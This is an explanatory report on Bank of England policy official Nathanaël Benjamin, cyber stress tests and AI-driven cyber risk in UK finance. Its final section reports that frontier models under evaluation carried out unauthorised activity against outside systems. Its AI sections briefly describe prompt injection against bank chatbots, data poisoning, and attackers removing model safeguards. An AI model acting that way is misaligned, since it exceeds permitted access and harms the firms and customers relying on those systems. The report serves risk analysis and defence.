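# Nathanaël Benjamin on AI, cyber risk and operational resilience in finance

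## Benjamin's post and how the Bank of England tests for cyber disruption

Nathanaël Benjamin has been the Bank of England's Executive Director for Financial Stability Strategy and Risk and a member of its Financial Policy Committee (FPC) since December 2023. The FPC identifies and acts on risks to the UK financial system as a whole. Its remit includes cyber attacks because an attack on one bank or supplier can stop payments at many others, and AI is a growing part of its work on them. Benjamin has said little in public about cyber attacks or AI, and most of the Bank's statements on them come from the FPC collectively or from his colleagues.

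### The official and the committee

Benjamin's background is in financial risk rather than computer security. According to his official Bank of England biography, *Nathanaël Benjamin*, he has a doctorate in applied probability from Oxford. In 2004 he joined the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, where he supervised how firms measured their risks. He was on secondment at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York from 2008 to 2010, during the financial crisis, and worked on the first public stress test of US banks. Back in London, he ran the division that prepared the Bank of England to run the same stress test on all the major UK banks at once. In the Bank's *Questionnaire for Nathanaël Benjamin on their appointment to the FPC*, he calls himself "one of the architects" of the first such UK test.

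In 2015 he took charge of a new function that controls financial risk on the Bank's own balance sheet, and in 2020 he was its interim chief financial officer. From October 2021 he oversaw the supervision of international banks in the UK, and in that role he helped handle the failures of Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank.

His first term on the FPC ran to 3 December 2026. The next day, the Bank announced that its Governor, Andrew Bailey, had reappointed him after consulting the Chancellor. His second term ends on 3 December 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Reappoints Nathanaël Benjamin to FPC Through Dec. 3, 2029* (2026).

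The FPC has 13 members: six Bank staff, five outsiders, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, which regulates how firms treat customers and markets) and a non-voting Treasury representative. Its primary objective is financial stability, and its secondary objective is to support the government's economic policy. Most of its tools are financial. It can raise or cut the countercyclical capital buffer, which is extra capital that banks hold to keep lending in bad times. It has also recommended limits on mortgages that are large relative to the borrower's income. It can make recommendations to other regulators too, as it did in March 2023 about a type of pension investment fund whose forced selling had amplified a market crisis the previous autumn.

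None of those tools can restart a failed computer system, so the FPC depends heavily on the regulators of individual firms, above all the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. The PRA examines whether a given bank can keep its services running and recover them when they fail, while the FPC considers what happens when several banks fail together, or when a sensible decision at one bank causes problems for the rest.

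The committee collectively set out this division of labour in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, published on 27 March 2024, less than four months after Benjamin joined. *Financial Stability in Focus* covers operational resilience, the ability of firms and the financial system to keep providing vital services through disruption and to recover from it. The FPC holds that only firms, under their own supervisors, can repair their internal weaknesses, and that doing so is necessary but may not be enough. Some weaknesses exist only in the system as a whole: a market that relies on very few providers, software that many firms share, or connections so complex that nobody can see where a failure will spread.

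### How one incident spreads

An attack on a technology supplier in the United States shows how disruption can spread between banks. The FPC took the case from research by Kotidis and Schreft published in 2022. Several banks used the supplier, and the attack left them unable to send payments as usual over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system. Banks fund their outgoing payments partly with the money that comes in during the day, so other banks that the attack had not directly affected received less than they expected and ran short. They drew down their reserves or borrowed, some from the central bank, which stopped the shortage from spreading further.

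If the borrowing had not been enough, or if customers had begun to wonder which bank would be next, depositors might have pulled money out of healthy banks and lenders might have held on to their cash. The FPC considers this loss of confidence the most likely route from an outage to a financial crisis. Staff can process payments by hand and banks can find other funding, but lost confidence is hard to restore.

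As of March 2024, the Bank of England reported, no operational incident in the UK's financial sector had caused financial instability. But ransomware, which locks a victim's data until they pay, had disrupted financial firms. In January 2023 criminals used it against ION, a supplier of derivatives clearing services with few competitors, and disrupted trade processing at other firms. That November a similar attack on ICBC Financial Services, a US broker, disrupted trading in US government bonds. Traders had several other ways to deal, and the damage was limited. The two cases suggest that the availability of substitutes matters as much as the attacker's skill.

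Before the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, financial regulators had no general power over suppliers such as cloud companies. The Act lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if so many financial firms rely on it that its failure could threaten stability. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA may then make rules for the services that the supplier sells to the financial sector. Their first proposals, in December 2023, covered risk management, testing, information-gathering and incident reporting. The FPC undertook to monitor whether the regime reduces systemic risk, meaning the risk that disruption spreads beyond the failure of one firm and affects services that households and businesses depend on.

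### Impact tolerances

Regulators assume that some disruption will get through, so they ask firms to set limits for it in advance. Under rules in force since March 2022, each firm must identify its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the maximum tolerable disruption to that service, often stated as a length of time. The firm must then test itself against severe but plausible scenarios and fix whatever would push it over the limit. Its board must approve the results. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to show that they could comply. The largest banks, and insurers above a size threshold, must also take account of the harm their outages could do to the wider system.

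The limit is the same whatever causes the outage. PYMNTS's *BoE Urges UK Payment Firms to Upgrade Operational Resilience* reports a scenario that a Bank official gave to payment firms, in which a chief executive rings early in the morning to say that critical systems are down and nobody yet knows whether a cyber attack or the weather is the cause.

The FPC has set one tolerance of its own, in March 2021, for critical payments. The financial system should be able to complete them by the end of the "value date", the day on which they are due. This is a deadline and not a number of hours, which has odd consequences. Take an invented bank that has house purchases and company payrolls to pay on a Tuesday, through a payment system that closes at 6 pm, and that treats the FPC's deadline as its own:

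- Its systems fail at 9 am and return at 2 pm. Staff clear the queue by 5 pm. Customers have had a bad day, but every payment has arrived on its due date and the bank is within the tolerance.
- Its systems fail at 3 pm and return at 8 pm. The outage is again five hours long, but the payments go out on Wednesday. The bank has breached the tolerance, buyers have not completed on their houses, and other banks have gone without money they were counting on that evening.

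The second bank could still have met the deadline by rerouting its payments through another system before closing time. How well this works depends on how much the bank has practised it.

Recovering quickly can also do harm. If an attacker has altered the account details on queued payments, a bank that hurries to meet the deadline may send the money to the thief. In March 2023 the FPC amended its tolerance to allow for cases in which recovery by the end of the day would harm financial stability more than delay would, and cases in which a firm cannot recover until someone else, such as the operator of a payment system, has done so. In both cases, firms must still have planned, tested and invested so that they can limit the damage until the service returns.

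### What happens in a cyber stress test

In a Bank of England cyber stress test, firms work through a severe hypothetical cyber incident to show whether the financial system could contain it and recover. The FPC first called for regular tests of this kind in 2017.

The Bank begins by choosing a vital service and inventing an attack on it. It invites the firms that the service depends on most, along with some smaller ones, and participation is voluntary. Firms must assume the attack has succeeded, but they may adapt the details to their own systems as long as the scenario stays equally severe. Each firm works out what would fail, what it would do, how long recovery would take and who else would suffer, then shares the results with the Bank. In the 2024 test, firms also supplied data and attended workshops. The Bank then publishes a letter with general findings. Neither of the two most recent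 letters gives scores or names the participants, so outsiders cannot tell from them how many firms would have met the FPC's deadline.

The 2022 test concerned retail payments. In the scenario, an attacker helped by a malicious insider changes the payee details at two firms at once to divert payments, and the firms discover it outside business hours. The test was a desktop exercise without a pass mark. Sarah Breeden, who then held Benjamin's present post, and Duncan Mackinnon, the executive director for supervisory risk specialists, reported the results in *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (2023). They put most emphasis on coordination. Firms needed to know beforehand how others would act, and who could take decisions for the sector at night if the usual committees could not meet quickly enough. Firms also needed messages drafted in advance and ways to reroute payments at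 scale.

The exercise also suggested that, while payments were still stuck, banks could help keep the public calm by handing out emergency cash or extending overdrafts, provided they had built processes to do so for very large numbers of people. Before they could safely start again, they would need a clean copy of the corrupted data, probably from the payment system's operator. The FPC used the test as part of its evidence for amending its tolerance that same month.

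The next test, in 2024, moved from retail payments to wholesale markets. It covered settlement, the step after a trade in which securities and cash change hands. Participants included large and specialist banks, and representatives of insurers and building societies played the part of customers. They worked through a suspected cyber attack, a confirmed one and a longer one, each of which undermined trust in the settlement data. Benjamin was one of two people who signed the letter setting out the findings, dated 9 July 2025. It is an official document, and nothing in it identifies a view as his alone.

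Mackinnon and Benjamin (2025), in *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test*, found that participants had mature recovery plans, but that most did not properly understand the FPC's tolerance or how their own outage could lead to financial instability. Some chose to process no transactions during the disruption, because a partial service would make the records harder to reconcile afterwards. Others thought that FCA rules on fair treatment prevented them from prioritising some customers' payments over others. The FCA said that prioritising the payments that matter most for stability is unlikely to break the rules, and that rigidly processing payments in order is more likely to.

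Disconnection was the hardest problem. When a bank comes under attack, it and the firms connected to it must each decide whether to cut the links between them. Cutting them keeps the infection from spreading but also blocks workarounds, such as manual processing, that would keep the most important payments moving. Participants acknowledged that waiting for independent assurance that it was safe to reconnect could take longer than both their own tolerances and the FPC's allowed. The caution that protects each firm could therefore cause the whole sector to exceed the FPC's tolerance. Mackinnon and Benjamin encouraged firms to explore whether they could keep a reduced connection open, which seems sensible, though they did not show that it would work in a real attack.

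The Bank plans to hold its next exercise in 2027, with a scenario that involves frontier AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models available at a given time.

### How it differs from a capital stress test and from CBEST

In the stress tests that Benjamin helped to build after the financial crisis, the Bank imagines a deep recession or a market crash, estimates the losses, and checks whether banks would have enough capital left to keep lending. The Bank's 2024 test did not require banks to submit projections. Better Regulation reported that the Bank instead used its own estimates to test banks against two hypothetical economic shocks. A cyber test could not work that way, because the result depends on what firms would decide to do and on systems that only they know in detail.

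More capital would not help much either. It absorbs losses, but according to the 2025 letter it "does not mitigate the impacts of operational disruption". A solvent bank can still be unable to send a payment, and its customers meanwhile need money to replace the payments that have not arrived. In the 2024 test, the banks providing settlement services could lend them this money at first, but knew too little about their customers' finances to be sure of continuing in a longer incident.

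CBEST is a testing scheme in which specialists imitate real attackers against a financial firm's live systems, using intelligence about the methods such attackers favour. It dates from 2014 and covers banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructure such as payment systems. A CBEST test can reveal weaknesses in a particular firm's defences, whereas a cyber stress test assumes the attacker is already inside and does not assess those defences. Good results in one are therefore weak evidence of how a firm would do in the other. In their 2025 report on CBEST, quoted in American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*, the regulators wrote that they continued to find gaps in firms' "foundational cyber defenses".

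## What Benjamin said about AI and cyber risk, 2023 to 2025

### The appointment questionnaire

Benjamin first commented on AI and cyber risk as an FPC member in the Bank of England questionnaire on his appointment. The Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that questions senior Bank officials, published it on 9 January 2024, the day it interviewed him. His priorities included better oversight of operational resilience, which he listed after work on investment funds, private credit and emerging risks. He wrote that he had seen first-hand how much resilience matters to individual institutions and how it can affect the whole system, but gave no example.

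He also praised the FPC's record on operational resilience in one sentence, citing its impact tolerances, cyber stress tests and work on critical third parties, but gave no evidence. In the same answer, he supported his praise for the FPC's work on bank capital by saying that the main capital ratio of the major UK banks had risen from about 7% in 2009 to 14.8% in the third quarter of 2023.

He raised AI near the end, when he could name risks that earlier questions had missed. He expected it to make financial firms more efficient and better at managing risk. But he thought its wider adoption "could conceivably" threaten the whole system by amplifying herding, in which many firms make the same trades at the same time, or by increasing cyber risk and the links between firms. He added that it was "not clear that sectoral regulation is keeping pace", and wrote that the FPC would consider the subject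 in 2024.

Benjamin also wanted more progress on international cyber work, though he did not say what it should achieve. He argued that new forms of digital money, if properly regulated, could make payments safer by reducing their dependence on any single system. The ION and ICBC attacks also suggest that such dependence is risky.

### The hearing of 9 January 2024

The fullest exchange is in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024). The chair asked how the FPC would deal with growing risks from AI. Benjamin replied that the public and private sectors were "still in the foothills" of understanding it. He first described the risk that a single firm's decisions might get worse as machines made more of them, which he said was a matter for the PRA.

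He then named three risks to the system as a whole. AI could lead firms to herd, or to behave in ways that exaggerate booms and busts. It could concentrate the sector's dependence on the critical third parties that supply the technology. And existing cyber risk would become "even more acute" once AI was widely used.

He did not explain how any of this would happen. The remark about cyber risk is particularly hard to interpret, because he did not say whose use of AI he had in mind. He may have meant that banks would install AI systems with new weaknesses, or that criminals would use AI to make attacks cheaper or better, even against banks that use no AI. His questionnaire had linked cyber risk to the financial system's adoption of AI, which suggests the first reading, but neither text is clear enough to confirm it.

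When asked whether he would lead the Bank's work on AI, Benjamin said it would cut across the whole institution and financial stability would be one part of it. The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), from an October hearing on AI in financial services, lists Jonathan Hall as the FPC's witness, which is consistent with Benjamin's earlier answer.

The chair next asked how worried people should be about a "quantum apocalypse". The phrase usually refers to the day when a quantum computer can break the encryption that protects payments and bank records, but she defined it more loosely, as massive power to attack the financial system. Benjamin asked whether she meant AI, and she said no. He then spoke about cyber risk in general, saying that it was a worry and one of the important risks to financial stability at the time, and that the Bank's cyber stress tests "kick the tyres". Neither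 of them mentioned encryption, and Benjamin gave no view on quantum computing itself.

Another MP, Drew Hendry, asked how long the remaining work on AI would take and how hard it would be to put the right rules in place. Benjamin replied that regulators already had a toolkit for operational resilience. A good argument for this, which he did not make, is that impact tolerances apply whatever the cause of an outage, so they already cover an AI-assisted attack. The argument does not extend to herding, which can happen when all systems are working normally.

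The claim also fits poorly with the doubt he expressed in his questionnaire about whether regulation was keeping pace. Perhaps he meant that the general tools existed but the detailed rules lagged behind. He did not say so, and no MP in this exchange asked him about the questionnaire answer. He had just cited a 2022 discussion paper on AI from the regulators. The FPC later acknowledged that some respondents to that paper had identified places where existing rules might need to change.

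When Hendry pressed him, Benjamin said he expected it to take "several years for the use of AI to be decided". This time he gave a reason, which was that AI was still used much less than it might be in future. That is a fair reason for patience about herding and dependence on suppliers, since both grow only as financial firms adopt the technology. But it is a poor reason for patience about cyber attacks, because criminals do not have to wait for banks to decide how to use AI.

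Hendry then asked whether the work was urgent enough. Benjamin said AI was receiving more focus and had risen in "profile". When Hendry asked what that meant, Benjamin said it meant relative priorities. He gave no deadline, budget or number of staff, so MPs had nothing to check the answer against later.

### January 2025: a speech and a second hearing

A year later Benjamin gave a speech on stress testing. Central Banking's *Stress-test findings should be combined* reported his main proposal, which was to bring together the results of exercises that the Bank had run separately. Most of the speech concerned capital and markets, but Benjamin said the Bank would "increasingly need to focus on such non-financial stresses" as cyber attacks. He noted that the Bank had run cyber stress tests since 2019 and that geopolitical tension made attacks more likely. He attached a note that the views were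 not necessarily those of the FPC, so the speech is better evidence of his own thinking than the stress test letter he signed with Mackinnon that July.

He proposed "joining the dots" between tests of banks, insurers, clearing houses and whole markets. He used cyber risk to show why this was needed, but did not say whether the cyber stress test would be included. It would be a natural candidate, because a test that covers only recovery times, or only cash, would miss part of what happened in the Fedwire case.

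Benjamin also argued that publishing results puts useful pressure on firms and helps them prepare for trouble. The Bank has published firm-by-firm results for its capital stress tests, but not for its recent cyber tests. An obvious argument for this difference, which he did not discuss, is that a public list of weak banks would help attackers choose their targets. He mentioned AI in the speech only in passing, saying that banks needed better data to make the most of it.

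On 29 January 2025 he appeared before MPs again, with Andrew Bailey and two external members of the FPC, Colette Bowe and Liz Oakes. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had been volatile that week, and the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) records Harriett Baldwin asking whether the FPC had changed its view of the risks from AI. Benjamin first distinguished the share prices of technology companies from the effects of the technology. He then described two phases of adoption, in which financial firms first use AI to automate what they already do and later let it make judgements, such as what to trade.

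Benjamin described the dangers more specifically than he had a year before. He said that decisions made with AI could push firms into the same market positions, and that firms using the same tools might depend on a critical supplier few people had heard of. A single firm might also adopt an AI-based strategy without understanding how it would affect the market. Baldwin suggested that these dangers could amplify instability, and Benjamin agreed: "It could, absolutely." He said the FPC was still working out how these effects would reach the financial system and would soon publish its thoughts.

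Benjamin did not mention cyber risk in his answer about AI. He was giving examples, so the omission does not mean he had changed his mind. But Bowe noticed it, remarking a little later that they had "not really touched much on cyber", although it underlay the whole discussion. When Benjamin spoke about cyber risk within a month of this answer, he hardly mentioned AI.

### The FPC's April 2025 report on AI

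The FPC itself linked AI to cyber risk on 9 April 2025, in the Bank of England's report on AI in the financial system. The report gives the committee's collective view and does not identify Benjamin's contribution. The FPC chose four areas to watch: the use of AI in banks' and insurers' main financial decisions, its use in markets, the sector's reliance on AI suppliers, and the threat from cyber attacks.

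The FPC distinguished between two ways AI could increase the risk of cyber attacks, which Benjamin had left unclear in 2024. Attackers could use AI to launch more attacks and make them more sophisticated, and financial firms could create new vulnerabilities by using AI themselves. For example, an attacker might tamper with the data a model learns from so that it later makes mistakes that benefit the attacker, which is known as data poisoning. An attacker might also type carefully worded instructions into a bank's customer chatbot to make it reveal confidential information. This is called prompt injection, and it requires no break-in because the chatbot is open to the public.

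The FPC also devoted one sentence to quantum computing, saying that the authorities would need to monitor whether attackers could eventually combine it with AI.

Defenders can use AI too, for example to spot malicious software or suspicious payments. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the FCA, 64% of firms said they used or planned to use AI to detect fraud, and 62% said the same of cybersecurity. Firms expected the security benefits to grow considerably over the next three years, but they also expected AI-related cyber risk to grow. The FPC concluded that there might be an "arms race" and that the overall effect on financial stability was uncertain. That was a reasonable conclusion from the evidence it had, since the survey did not test whether firms' defences worked.

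An attack becomes a matter for the FPC when it disrupts important markets or vital services. The committee's main example was a group of large firms that all use the same AI model, with the same hidden flaw. An attacker who found the flaw at one firm could exploit it at all of them. The failure of a shared supplier could do similar damage without any attacker. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused outages around the world, including at banks and payment services. The FPC warned that if banks came to rely on a few AI models to serve customers, the loss of one model could leave many banks unable to make urgent payments.

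The FPC thought that some AI suppliers might eventually qualify as critical third parties, but that specialised ones could be hard to identify. Benjamin had raised the same problem in January when he spoke of little-known suppliers. Firms may not be able to help much, because about half of those in the survey said they only partly understood the AI they used.

The FPC proposed no new rules. It planned to watch developments through surveys, supervisors and contacts abroad, and raised the possibility of stress tests built around AI-enabled threats. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), in which the authorities and financial firms work together on handling disruption, already had an industry taskforce writing attack scenarios.

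### When fraud threatens the system

The FPC warned that generative AI, which produces text, sound and images, could make fraudsters' schemes more effective and harder to detect. A phishing message, which tricks the recipient into handing over money or a password, is more convincing when it mentions the recipient's colleagues and recent purchases. A deepfake can add a familiar voice or face.

Benjamin himself does not mention deepfakes or AI-enabled fraud in the questionnaire, in his answers on AI to MPs in January 2024 and January 2025, or in his speeches of January, June and December 2025. The FPC's report covers both, but briefly, and does not say exactly where fraud stops being a problem for its victims and becomes one for the financial system. Some invented cases help to locate the line:

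- A fraudster clones a finance director's voice and persuades an employee to send £5 million to the wrong account. The company has lost a lot of money, but the payment system has worked normally and nobody else's payment is late.
- Fraudsters use cloned voices to rob 10,000 bank customers. This is a serious failure of consumer protection and may cost the banks a great deal in refunds. They can meet the cost from profits or capital, and they stay open.
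- Cloned voices and faces defeat an identity check that most large banks buy from the same company. The banks suspend phone and app payments until they can tell customers from impostors. Millions of people cannot pay their rent, including those whom no fraudster has approached.
- A cloned voice persuades a bank's IT help desk to reset an administrator's password. The fraudster steals nothing that day, but now has a way into the systems that process payments.

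The first two cases are losses. The identity-check case meets the FPC's test because a vital service has stopped, and the help-desk case could lead to another that meets it. The amount stolen is a poor guide to how serious a case is, since nothing is stolen in the one that could end worst. CMORG's taskforce was working on a scenario similar to the identity-check case, in which attackers use generative AI to bypass security and authentication controls on a large scale.

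The second case could also become a wider problem if enough customers stopped trusting their bank to tell them apart from an impostor and moved their money.

### The June 2025 speech on choosing risks

With so many possible dangers, the FPC has to decide which deserve its time. Benjamin (2025), in *Picking what matters*, a speech to investment managers on 11 June, offered four questions as rules of thumb:

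- Is the issue systemic, both in its structure and under plausible scenarios?
- Are other authorities already dealing with most of it?
- More broadly, is work to reduce the risk under way?
- Has anything material changed?

The FPC first investigates whether a risk could disrupt vital services. If so, the FPC can act, or support another authority that is acting. If the risk is not systemic, or someone is already reducing it, the FPC only monitors it. Benjamin placed AI among the risks the FPC was investigating, along with climate change and the growing concentration of critical suppliers. Elsewhere in the speech, he recommended AI adoption as a way to raise productivity and said it could bring new operational risks, but he did not mention cyber attacks.

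He did not apply the questions to fraud either, but they give sensible results there. The cloned finance director case fails the first question. The shared identity check case passes it, and the FPC would then need to know whether the FCA or the banks were already fixing the check.

Benjamin's other main point was that the financial system cannot prepare for every shock. He said nobody can predict them all, and trying to guard against them all would produce the "stability of the graveyard", in which safety measures stifle growth. He had used the same phrase in January. He said firms should therefore prepare for severe but plausible events, and the authorities should keep tools ready for the rest. His example of such a tool was a new Bank of England facility that can lend to pension funds and insurers when the government bond market stops working.

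The argument is persuasive for financial shocks, because a central bank can create money quickly and lend it to whoever has run short. It is weaker for cyber attacks, because emergency lending cannot restore a corrupted database, so more has to be done beforehand. Benjamin did not say whether his balance between preparation and rescue should differ for operational shocks.

### The cost of cyber defence

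Benjamin came closest to addressing cost in a December 2025 speech in Newcastle about economic growth. He was presenting recommendations that the FPC had published the day before, so the content reflected the committee's collective view. He described the high cost of cyber resilience as an obstacle to innovation, particularly for fintechs, which are technology-based financial companies and often small.

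This speech also contains his clearest explanation of how an attack works. Many attackers, he said, break into a supplier to reach the larger companies it serves. A small fintech with a big bank among its customers therefore needs strong defences, even though paying for them may hold back its growth. Such a company could easily be too small to count as a critical third party and still give an attacker a way into the bank.

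Benjamin said that "rapid technological advances" were increasing the risk of disruption, but he did not name AI as one of them. He presented AI as a source of productivity, and cyber risk as one reason new technology was expensive to adopt. The remedies he listed were mostly forms of help: more information about threats, guidance written for fintechs, safe environments for testing new products, and shared work through CMORG. Good guidance could help a small company choose the right protection, but the company would still have to pay for it.

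## How more capable AI changed the assessment in 2026

### The charge of "wait and see"

In January 2024 an MP asked Benjamin whether the Bank's work on AI was urgent enough. Two years later, in a January 2026 report on AI in financial services, the Treasury Committee accused regulators of taking a "wait and see" approach. It wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, and the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026. The committee could not see why the Treasury had been so slow to use powers it had held for more than a year, and said the FPC should, if necessary, formally recommend that the Treasury act faster.

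The Bank's Deputy Governor for financial stability replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She rejected the description and listed what the Bank had been doing. It had surveyed firms, held roundtables with banks and insurers, and set up a consortium with industry to study the risks. CMORG's AI taskforce had published two attack scenarios for firms to test themselves against. She called the Bank's approach to regulation "technology-agnostic", meaning that the rules set out what firms must achieve whatever tools they use.

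Benjamin had defended the Bank on similar grounds in 2024, when he told MPs that regulators already had a toolkit for operational resilience. Breeden agreed with the MPs that stress tests were valuable, and she could point to more work than he could because the Bank was already adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. Her answer on suppliers was weaker because the new regime did not yet cover any cloud or AI companies. Treasury officials were still gathering evidence and had not designated any.

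On the same day, the FPC published its view that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, though the risk could rise quickly. That may well have been right, but banks' adoption of AI, which was also the basis of Benjamin's case for patience in 2024, is a poor guide to the threat from attackers. The FPC was also monitoring the outside cyber threat, which looked considerably worse by the end of April.

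### What the new models could do

The assessment changed with Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic. In a letter to the Treasury Committee on 9 July, Bailey (2026) described it as the first model to reach a new level of cyber capability, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as another step change. Both could work through long software tasks, use tools and recover from their own errors. An attacker needs the same abilities to find and exploit a vulnerability, a flaw in a program that lets an outsider misuse it.

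The FPC, including Benjamin, set out the evidence that month in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which does not give members' individual views. Much of the evidence came from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models. Two years earlier, the best models could complete only short, self-contained cyber tasks. Now they could, with little human help, carry out multi-stage attacks that would take skilled professionals days. In one test, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to work out how an unfamiliar program operated, compared with about 12 hours for a human expert.

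Recent models also completed both of the institute's harder "cyber ranges", which are simulated attacks on small company networks. No earlier model had completed either. But nobody was defending those networks, whereas large banks employ staff to detect intruders. The FPC accepted that the tests did not show that a model could reliably break into a well-defended target undetected.

The results from real software are more convincing. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. The security company Palo Alto Networks usually announces fewer than five vulnerabilities a month, but in May it announced 26 and credited AI with finding most of the problems. Models also found old flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security. These findings helped defenders, but an attacker with the same model could have found the same flaws.

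In May, before the FPC finished its assessment, the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury said in a joint statement that the models' cyber capabilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at greater speed and lower cost. This was blunter than the FPC's July wording, which put more weight on the difference between laboratory tests and attacks on a defended bank. The three authorities told firms to make sure their boards understood the risk, fix flaws faster, keep track of software from outside suppliers, limit access to their systems and prepare for recovery. They also asked firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences that could keep pace with an attack.

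These steps did not require a new kind of regulation. Bailey described them as part of the existing operational resilience framework, and this partly supports Benjamin's 2024 claim. It was less clear whether firms could use that framework quickly enough.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain

According to Bailey, the balance depends on how quickly and thoroughly firms improve how they find and fix flaws, how the technology develops, and how soon malicious actors get the best models.

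Firms have the most direct control over their own repairs. Old systems and long approval procedures slow this work, as does software that firms did not write and cannot fix themselves. Small firms often lack the staff. In December 2025, Benjamin described the cost of cyber defence as a burden on fintechs. The FPC returned to the subject in July, suggesting that the new threat might strengthen the case for shared defences that small firms could use.

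An attacker needs only one overlooked flaw, while a defender has to deal with all the serious ones, including those at its suppliers, without interrupting the service. A model that became much better at finding flaws but only slightly better at testing repairs would therefore help attackers more, even if both sides had it.

In July, defenders had better access to the most powerful models than attackers did, because the developers offered those models only to trusted users or put safeguards on them, and heavy use was expensive. The FPC expected these barriers to delay misuse rather than prevent it. Criminals can get around safeguards, take over a legitimate customer's account or steal a model, and prices have been falling.

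They may also be able to wait for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The Bank of England cited evidence that these models were only four to eight months behind the best closed ones and that users could often remove their safeguards easily. On that estimate, a capability that appeared in April could be available to almost anyone between August and December. UK Finance, the banking trade body, said the urgency came from the speed of this spread.

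The FPC combined these uncertainties into three scenarios. In the best, defenders stay ahead, but banks must make constant repairs and depend more on a few AI companies. In the worst, attackers soon get the best models, firms adapt slowly, and the backlog of known but unrepaired flaws grows until one weakness exposes several firms at once. The third is perhaps the most instructive. Large banks defend themselves well, but a small shared supplier or a telecoms or energy company fails, and services stop at several banks together.

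### Why faster patching can cause outages

To fix a software flaw, a bank has to confirm that the flaw is real, judge how serious it is, find every system that contains it, test the patch (a correction to the program) and install it on computers that customers are using. AI can shorten the search for flaws more than it shortens these steps. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had disclosed 1,596 of them, about 7%, to the software's maintainers.

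More patches also mean more mistakes. To use invented numbers, suppose a bank makes 1,000 software changes a month and one in every hundred causes a fault. That is ten faults a month. If the bank has to make 5,000 changes with the same care, it will have 50 faults, and if the hurry also doubles the error rate, it will have 100, even without an attack. Most would be minor, but a fault in a payment system at 3 pm might be serious.

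A faulty patch from a shared supplier can reach many banks on the same day, much as the CrowdStrike update did in 2024. The FPC expected that firms would need to patch faster and more often in all three scenarios, including the best. Bailey told MPs that the extra patching work could become a source of systemic risk even without malicious use of AI.

Delaying a patch is also dangerous. On 19 November the Bank, the PRA and the FCA published a set of practices for AI-related cyber risk. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reported their view that attackers with advanced AI could exploit a flaw within hours or days, instead of the weeks or months they once needed. A bank that spends three weeks testing a patch may therefore be attacked through the flaw before it installs the patch.

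The regulators recommended continuous monitoring for weaknesses, starting with systems that face the internet. They also encouraged automatic patching where feasible, especially "hot patching", which does not interrupt the service. This would remove one cause of outages, but a patch can still contain a mistake, so banks would also need to be able to reverse it quickly. Banks would still need checks when using AI to find flaws because, as the regulators noted, the same AI system can give different results when it assesses the same software twice.

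### What changed in testing

Many of the remedies in the Bank's earlier cyber stress tests depended on other organisations or systems still working. A bank could reroute payments through another system, borrow from a healthy bank or get clean data from the payment system's operator. If an attack disables several firms and a supplier they share, those remedies may fail together, and the supplier may be unable to help all its customers at once.

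That is a good reason for the change Bailey described in July. He expected tests to give more weight to disruption at several firms at once and to failures that spread through shared technology. AI had also made more serious scenarios count as "severe but plausible", the standard that firms must already plan for. The rule could therefore require more preparation than a year earlier without any change in its wording.

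AI companies are a new kind of shared supplier in these scenarios. If most banks rely on two or three models to find and repair their flaws, losing one would weaken many banks' defences at once, possibly in the middle of an attack. The FPC identified this dependence as a risk even in its best scenario.

In July UK Finance said the Bank was considering AI scenarios for CBEST and for STAR-FS, another of the authorities' cyber testing schemes. By November the Bank was updating CBEST to reflect what attackers could now do, according to Business Quarter. The Bank also opened a forum in July where regulators, the Treasury, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and firms with access to advanced models could share what they learned. Its published material covers how to build the software "harnesses" that keep a model under control while it works on cyber defence. In October CMORG simulated the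 disruption of a global cloud provider.

The measures differ a good deal in how far they had got:

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Operational resilience rules, including impact tolerances | In force, whatever the cause of the disruption |
| Critical third parties regime | Final rules since November 2024; in July, Bailey expected the Treasury to designate suppliers within days |
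| Joint statement of May 2026 | In use as guidance on the existing rules |
| AI practices of 19 November | Available to firms, but not binding |
| Wider guidance on managing cyber risk | Open for consultation until 26 February 2027; would add no new rules |
| CBEST | Update under way |
| Exercise for the authorities on simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI | On the calendar for December 2026 |
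| Cyber stress test with a frontier AI scenario | On the calendar for 2027 |
| Higher recovery standards for the most important systems | Under consideration in July 2026 |

The last item could matter most. One option was a "bare metal rebuild", in which a firm reinstalls its systems from scratch on clean, isolated machines. Another was a stand-in facility to provide a minimum service while the main one was down. Both would be expensive. By raising them, the FPC acknowledged that the current recovery standard might not be enough, which went further than Benjamin did at the 2024 hearing.

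### The evidence of autumn 2026

The limits the FPC had relied on in July soon looked less secure. Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* that models under evaluation at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute had engaged in unauthorised activity against outside systems. Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which monitors cross-border financial risks for the G20. In that role, he wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in August that frontier AI's cyber risk was the "most immediate concern" and that firms should prepare for simultaneous disruption.

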